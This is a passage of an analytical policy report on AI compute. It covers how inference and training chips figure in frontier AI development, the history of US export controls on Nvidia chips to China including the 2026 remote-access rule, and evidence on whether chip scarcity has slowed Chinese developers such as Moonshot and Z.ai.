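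Ord also considers a loop in which a model thinks for a long time, a new model learns to give the same answers without the long thinking, and the developer repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. At each stage, the program used a search through possible moves to play 25,000 games against itself, then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 36 hours, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player.

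If this worked for language models, the finished model would be cheap to run, and its developer could deploy many copies immediately. Its weights would be well worth stealing, because a thief would get the benefit of inference that someone else had paid for. The first human-level systems could then have the sudden effect that Ord's first case avoids. Ord warns that they could also arrive unseen, because the EU's rules count inference used in training toward their compute threshold but apply only once a company puts the model on the EU market. This is an argument for regulating companies as well as their released models.

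Ord was unsure whether the loop would work, because the gains might stop after a few rounds and no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it. Developers now use parts of it. DeepSeek's V4, for example, learned from more than ten specialist models, which resembles one round of the loop except that it had several teachers. Ord's second case seems to deserve at least as much attention as the first, because most of Anthropic's compute goes into making models rather than serving them.

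### Does serving customers lead to better models?

Revenue from customers helps pay for chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion of revenue left in 2025 after paying for inference, enough to cover 44% of its R&D compute, and investors had to fund the rest. Revenue from Claude still covered the cost of serving it in 2026, but Downing reports that Anthropic had signed contracts for about $800 billion of chips, equal to twenty years of spending at its third-quarter rate. The company can honour these contracts only if its revenue grows enormously or investors believe that it will.

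A company can train strong models without relying on this income. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had $27 million in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $9 million on inference for customers. The remaining $18 million was about a tenth of the $183 million it spent on R&D compute. Z.ai still trained some of the stronger open-weight models because investors paid for the training.

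This shows that a company can train good models while serving few people, but not that it can lead the field that way. Anthropic spent about eleven times as much on R&D compute in an average half-year of 2025. Z.ai could also learn from the leaders, and Denain and Wu list published research, rumours and training on the output of frontier models among the ways to do so. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The evidence that Z.ai trained on Claude's output is much weaker. Its model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned to do that from AI-written text on the web.

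A company can pay for a large fleet without relying on revenue from its own AI customers. Google and Meta can use money from their other businesses. SpaceX has built large data centres and now rents part of their capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google.

Customer data could also help by showing which tasks people care about and where the model fails. It is most likely to matter for work that no program can check, unlike the problems DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Published figures give little idea of how much customer data adds.

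A large fleet might contribute most by running AI agents that do research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. Anthropic thinks that "given enough compute", this could lead to an AI that designs its successor, though this has not happened yet.

Running the agents may not take many chips. By Epoch AI's rough count, the frontier laboratories have around 10,000 employees in total, and 1,000 H800s could run 37,000 copies of a model like V3. But the agents would also need chips to test their ideas. If each of the 37,000 had just one chip for experiments, the experiments would need 37 times as many chips as the agents. (With larger models and very long prompts, the agents' share would be much bigger.) AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* likewise projected that a leading company with automated research would use 5–10% of its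 compute to run the AIs and 35% for their experiments.

The importance of experiments also affects how one reads METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula in which

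progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With these exponents, doubling research labour, human or AI, speeds up progress by only 46%. To double the speed, the company has to double its R&D compute too. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula. If he is right, governments that want to slow automated research should restrict R&D compute. Chips that serve customers contribute to this research only through the money they earn, or when the company reassigns them to experiments.

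## Which inference compute do US export controls restrict?

US export controls restrict the most powerful AI chips, whether the buyer wants to train models or run them. But the limits are based mainly on arithmetic speed, and generating text depends more on memory bandwidth, so a chip can stay under the limits and still be very good at inference. Since 19 November 2026 the controls have also covered Chinese companies' large rentals of restricted chips in data centres outside China.

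### How the rules measure a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from making a chip look slower by quoting its speed at a higher precision.

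Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China. Some slower chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, also needed one. A lower tier with lighter requirements began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 short of the lower tier. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The chip therefore passed both tests, neither of which measured memory.

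| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The A100 needed a licence and the H20 did not, although the H20 has twice the memory bandwidth.

Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of rules that the bureau issued from December 2024 onward. The first restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips use. But it covered the memory only as a separate component, so a Chinese company could still buy the same memory inside an H20.

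### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. This closed the gap in the controls on memory, though the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and did not mention inference. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

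The US government reversed itself within about three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences to sell the H20, and in August President Trump said that the United States would receive 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

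Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse such licences, but it now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Those limits are just above AMD's MI325X and well below Nvidia's B200.

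An exporter must certify that American customers won't wait longer for their chips and that production for China won't take factory capacity from chips for the United States. It may ship to China at most half as much of a product as it has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and the application must list any users from China and several other countries. The facility that receives the chips must limit its customers' access to them for both training and inference.

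An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that it can test a sample from each batch. The testing must happen in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government introduced a 25% tariff on chips in the same performance range at the same time. The government uses this tariff to collect the share that Trump had announced.

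The bureau wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a loose standard. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ask to send 500,000 to China. That would be nearly 30% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The easier treatment also applies only to chips going to China. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for its own data centre in another country, the bureau would still apply a presumption of denial.

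The first H200s reached China only in August 2026. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) that the United States had approved up to 100,000 for each company, but that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia said the sales made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. It still left China out of its forecast, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

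Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would have bought 80,000 chips. At the rate used in the first section, one developer with all 80,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

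Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, announced on 17 November that the company was halting shipments of US-approved AI chips to China. The news cast doubt on a licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Huang was back by 4 December, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman do not expect business with China to return to what it was (*No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). The January rule still allows the sales, but Nvidia's latest forecast includes none.

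### The argument over selling inference chips

The dispute began with the H20 and was partly about whether inference chips help build frontier models. *Ban the H20*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP) and ChinaTalk, argued that these chips had become inputs to frontier development. Reinforcement learning supports that argument, because most of the hardware it uses can go to generating rollouts, as it did for INTELLECT-3, and the H20 is good at generating them.

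The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that inference chips do not by themselves create frontier models, and that banning their export gives up strategic benefits. The first point is correct but limited. A developer also needs a base model and chips that can update its weights, and the H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. DeepSeek would have needed nearly 14,000 H20s, instead of its 2,048 H800s, to pretrain V3 in the same two months.

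But Chinese developers already have strong base models, some of which anyone can download, and other chips to update them. Adding H20s lets such a developer generate more rollouts and move its faster chips from inference to training. H20s remove the bottleneck if the developer can't generate rollouts quickly enough, but they help much less if it lacks the chips to pretrain a better base model.

Nvidia argued that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips have to rewrite and retest them to run them on Huawei's, and a ban gives them a reason to do so. A ban also leaves the Chinese market to Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Lutnick defended the H20 decision similarly, saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

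The best reply is that American chips create dependence only if they replace Chinese ones. If Chinese factories can already sell every AI chip they make, an imported H20 or H200 adds to China's total compute without taking a sale from Huawei. Nvidia's case is much stronger if Chinese manufacturers have chips they can't sell, because imports then take customers and revenue from them.

The Chinese government's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 suggests that it will support domestic chips whatever the US allows, which makes lasting dependence unlikely. But it also suggests that the government sees dependence as a real danger, and that Nvidia's argument therefore has some force.

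Because the H20 was a poor training chip, defenders of its sale could separate running models from building them. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. With the approved maximum of 100,000 H200s, a single Chinese company could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. Leicht's point about inference chips therefore no longer helps supporters of H200 sales, who have to rely on the commercial and strategic benefits instead.

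### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent H100s that they could not import. The controls covered the physical chip, which stayed with its foreign owner during a rental. Law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014.

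In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips would be installed abroad. The bureau added that genuine data-centre operators who were following the rules did not have to stop their existing activities.

The rental rule came less than six months later. Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The release also states that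 the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau issued it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still regulates remote access through controls on the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a restricted chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers only after receiving its chips, the owner or operator must obtain the licence. The bureau decides on applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal.

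Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. That equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The table shows the equivalent numbers of other chips, with their combined memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Chips at 12 million TPP | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 2,500 |
| H200 | 758 | 3,600 |
| MI325X | 574 | 3,400 |
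| B200 | 333 | 2,700 |

The threshold has the same weakness as the limits that allowed H20 exports, but the effect is smaller. A company that rents chips for inference gets about 40% more memory bandwidth from H200s than from H100s before it reaches the limit.

A rental of this size is far too small for frontier pretraining. At the usual rate, 758 H100s would need about four months to pretrain V3 and more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But the reinforcement learning for R1 would easily fit within it, since the 512 H800s DeepSeek used have a combined TPP of about 8 million.

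At DeepSeek's reported inference rate, 758 chips could generate about 12 million answers of 10,000 tokens each in a day, or run 28,000 agents at once. That is plenty for a research project or a modest business, but far too little for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The rule therefore restricts large-scale inference but not most one-off uses.

Operators can't avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked so that they can share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute for Chinese customers from the rest.

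This definition's effect on reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the bureau applies it. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, uses them to generate rollouts, and sends each site new parameters through ordinary cloud storage, as Cursor did with Composer 2. The ten owners share nothing, so each could argue that it is under the limit. But the developer's software balances work across the sites and copies data to all of them, so together they look rather like a unified whole.

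It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer in a data centre or to all of them together. In its introduction to the rule, the bureau refers both to computing power for "an entity" and for "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries. If the limit applies to each customer, one data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence, but if it applies to all of them together, the second customer would exceed it. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up chips as important subjects for comments.

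### Existing services, five countries and recommender systems

A data centre that was already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", so it could be unable to buy its next generation of chips. Chips already in transit on 19 November can still arrive until 21 December, under certain conditions.

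The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers there to be a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted from these countries. American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The bureau warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules.

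In exchange, the bureau formally withdrew the broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and placed controls on some model weights. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Since then, most countries have faced no such licence requirement. The November rule restores it only for countries that had one before the Diffusion Rule, plus the five new countries.

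Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user, do not count toward the rental limit because, according to the bureau, they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception lets Chinese shopping and social media companies keep renting large numbers of chips abroad for that work. But the same chips can also run a language model, so enforcement depends on knowing how a customer uses them. If the customer switches from recommending videos to generating rollouts, the chips' owner needs a licence but may not notice the change.

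### Training, running and hosted models

The rule does not distinguish training from inference. The licence test is based on the amount of computing power and the location of the customer's headquarters, and the customer's purpose matters only for recommender systems. The rule's opening summary mentions only making training harder for companies from the restricted countries, but in the fuller explanation the bureau writes that it wants to deny computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

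That covers a Chinese developer that rents foreign chips to serve its own model, even if all the users are in Europe, because the data centre provides the computing power "to or for" the developer. Above 12 million TPP, the data centre needs a licence.

The rule is less clear about the use of a model that someone else hosts. Suppose a Chinese bank buys answers from a model that an American company runs in Japan. The bank's requests use the company's chips, but the bank can't load its own software onto them or train anything. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a broad reading of "indirect" would include the bank's use.

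But according to Wiley, the bureau has long held that letting foreigners use software on a company's own server is not an export, so long as they can't download it. The firm thinks the new rule narrows this position considerably without overturning it. Until the bureau settles the question, it is safest for a host to assume that very heavy use could count as an export. Even under that assumption, the bank would have to keep the equivalent of 758 H100s busy, which means about 1.4 million tokens a second at DeepSeek's rate.

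### What stays outside the controls

The controls do little to restrict chips already in China. Nvidia sold A800s, H800s, H20s and H200s there legally, and their owners can use them for training or inference. China also has smuggled chips, which the United States can't easily recover or switch off.

Chips that Chinese companies design and make in China don't need an American export licence either. The US government limits them indirectly, through controls on chipmaking equipment and on foreign factories. The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, but it has little power to enforce that inside China.

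Rentals below the limit remain legal, and a Chinese company can have several as long as the sites are not linked. The rule also applies only to chips in the main control categories. The H20 is not among them under the 2023 thresholds, so a foreign data centre could apparently rent out any number of similar chips. About 5,000 H20s have the same combined TPP as 758 H100s, 12 million, but eight times the memory bandwidth.

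Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap in the controls. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. This requires no export licence because the chips never leave the country. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use even when no one ships or transfers a chip.

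A Chinese company that releases a model's weights needs less computing power to reach customers abroad, because other companies can run the model for them. For example, a company in Germany can download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and run it on its own H200s for European customers. The rental rule doesn't apply, however many chips the German company uses, because it isn't providing computing power to a Chinese company. Moonshot doesn't need any chips to serve those customers. But it doesn't control the German company's chips, so it can't use them to generate rollouts for its next model.

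## Has scarce compute held Chinese developers back?

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, although China has perhaps a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. But Moonshot has had to turn customers away, and both it and Z.ai now face delays to their next models. China is the closest thing to a test of whether compute still limits AI progress, but the result is hard to interpret because Chinese developers have had far more American chips than export controls were meant to allow.

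### How far behind are the models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This also roughly compares China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The leader is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as Kimi on an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to do so, 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November.

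By 3 December the lag was 93 days. A model's score stays the same after release, so its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, was 95. On this measure, leading Chinese models moved closer to the frontier while the controls were in force.

The lag in days doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot began selling access to it in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Six weeks later the top closed models led Kimi by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models by then. Artificial Analysis also changes the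 tests in this index from time to time, which could account for some of the increase in the lead.

On Epoch AI's own general index, open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, so there is no sign on this index that open models are catching up.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier. The comparison used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet available. In July the AI Security Institute had put the lag of GLM-5.2, the previous version, at four to seven months. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on narrow hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer attacks against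 simulated networks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models, so open models were catching up in this field. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Some of the spread comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers can train models on similar ones. The three-month figure for Kimi may therefore be somewhat too low. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models, and the leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.

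### A shorter lag than the chip gap implies

Three estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China roughly agree. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or about seven to one. The essayist Dan Wang also gives a factor of seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one. Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months.

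If only compute mattered, a gap this large should mean a much longer lag than the one observed. At McGuire's rate of 4.2-fold a year, compute for frontier training runs takes 16 months to grow sevenfold and 18 months to grow ninefold, so a Chinese developer whose training runs were a seventh the size of American ones would be 16 months behind. Even on the private benchmarks, open models are only eight to ten months behind.

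This supports the view that chips matter less than the policymakers behind the export controls assumed, but the comparison is crude. A country's total compute doesn't determine the size of its best developer's largest run. Followers can also skip experiments that the leaders have already run, and they would have this advantage however many chips they had.

Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December, but Raschka found that at release it was 175 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and no export control limits what it can use at home. A six-month lag is therefore not by itself evidence of a chip shortage.

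### Customers turned away

According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their AI ambitions. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* described similar caution in the industry. Such statements should be read somewhat skeptically, and the companies' actions are better evidence, because a company that is behind has reason to blame its supplies and Feith quotes the leaders in support of tighter controls.

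Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that releasing the weights, which Moonshot planned to do later that month, would let users run the model on other companies' chips, though Moonshot would not collect subscription fees from them.

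Moonshot had already trained a model that people wanted, but it was short of chips to serve them. This problem isn't unique to China. Anthropic had far more chips and was cutting customers' quotas two months earlier. Export controls probably made Moonshot's shortage worse, but a start-up that underestimates demand can run out of capacity even without them.

China does not seem to lack places to put chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. These figures cover data centres of every kind, not just those used for AI. The American lead is 2.3 to one in data-centre capacity but seven or nine to one in AI compute, which suggests that chips are scarcer in China than buildings and power.

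### Models that come late

Evidence of a shortage of compute for training is more recent and more limited. Most of it comes from a Reuters story of 26 November 2026, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source thought new limits on renting chips could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

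In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, using an existing 750-billion-parameter model as the starting point. According to the company, changes to the design put GLM-5.4 level with models three or four times its size. If that is true, the company has made progress without a bigger base model, much as OpenAI did with o1 and o3. Z.ai still wants the larger model, however.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A model's lag behind the frontier grows daily until its successor arrives. If each release started 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, Moonshot's average lag would be about five months with six months between releases, and about eight with a year between them. The lag at release might grow too, since a company with fewer chips can do fewer experiments. The national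 lag would grow by less than Moonshot's, because users could switch to another Chinese developer's newer model in the meantime.

Releasing a model's weights helps with a shortage of chips for serving it, but not with a shortage of chips for training the next one. Outsiders can't easily tell the two shortages apart because the same chips can often do both jobs. A company that closes subscriptions may be saving its chips for training, and one that keeps serving everyone may finish its next model late.

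### Rented and smuggled chips

Before the November rule on remote access, nothing limited how much American compute Chinese developers could rent abroad. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted that cloud providers had not published the amount. According to an October estimate reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the rule.

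Restricted chips have also entered China itself. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip supply chain, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s. The newer B200 uses perhaps 2 kilowatts but does as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. If all the chips were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s.

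Part of the evidence for this figure comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore listed by Taiwan as an export to Malaysia and by China as an import from Taiwan. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

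Most of that mismatch could come from legal trade, because the trade category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far more than ordinary servers cost and about the price of a server full of AI chips. The researchers count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

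At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would draw between 0.3 and 0.45 gigawatts. The public statistics for 2026 account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must have come in earlier years or by routes that only the firm's private data cover. The 1.5-gigawatt figure could still be right, but outsiders can't check most of it.

The table puts the main sources of Chinese compute on one scale. The figure for Huawei comes from Epoch AI's estimates, discussed below.

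| Source | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 1.1–1.9 million |
| Chips rented abroad, 2026 | 1 million |
| Huawei's Ascend 910C, sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| H200s bought with US approval, 2026 | about 100,000 |

The list leaves out older chips such as the H800 and the H20, and other Chinese makes, and the dates don't quite match. Even so, rented and restricted chips together come to at least three times Huawei's contribution. China's record since 2022 therefore shows what happens when advanced American chips cost more and are harder to get, and is a poor test of what happens when a country can't get them.

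Enforcement was slow as well. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department delayed restrictions on the company for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist only on 23 November.

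Customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business after the November rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7% from its level at the end of October, according to The Business Times. Rental prices would be expected to fall if large Chinese customers had to leave, though they also move for many other reasons.

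### Less money as well as fewer chips

Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Brookings attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025. Even without export controls, Alibaba would probably have bought much less compute than Microsoft.

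The effects of export controls and a lack of money are difficult to separate. A company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them, and one that has too few chips to serve its customers earns less to spend on more. Z.ai, for example, relied on investors to fund most of its R&D compute in the first half of 2025. Some of the apparent lack of money may therefore be an effect of the controls.

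### What Huawei can supply

If American chips become harder to get, Chinese developers will depend more on Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates each chip at 0.76 of an H100. Together, the chips would equal about 690,000 H100s, less than half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

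That is still a lot of capacity for running models. Assuming each 910C could generate tokens at a third of the rate DeepSeek gets from an H800, all of them together could produce about 4.8 billion answers of 10,000 tokens a day with a model of V3's size. That is somewhat more than the number of messages ChatGPT was sending each day in autumn 2025, most of which were surely shorter.

But demand in China could use up this capacity. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If each asked for ten such answers a day, ByteDance would need about 650,000 of the Huawei chips for this one product.

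New supply is small compared with American production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Feith cites lower estimates from IFP, in which Huawei produces the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, or 1–2% of American production.

Huawei's main limit is now high-bandwidth memory, which the US controls also restrict, though Chinese factories are making more of it. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, giving it 99 times as much compute in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would produce only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

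Huawei's disadvantage may be smaller for inference than these totals suggest. For long answers, where memory matters most, it could be closer to 11-fold than to 99-fold. Nvidia's memory is probably faster, so 11-fold is the best case for Huawei. But if the projection is roughly right, domestic chips will ease China's shortage of inference compute well before they ease its shortage of training compute.

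Training on Huawei's chips has gone less smoothly. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that the chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. It also reported that most inference on DeepSeek's models, measured in tokens, still ran on Western hardware. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of domestic ones only when they have to.

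Some Chinese developers now appear willing to train models on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of this as an open question. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. Putting so many chips in one place suggests that DeepSeek also intends to use them for training, since it could serve users from many smaller sites.

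Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows roughly what domestic chips can do today. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings, estimated how much power the chips inside could draw, and combined this with Huawei's sales. They estimated the site's compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

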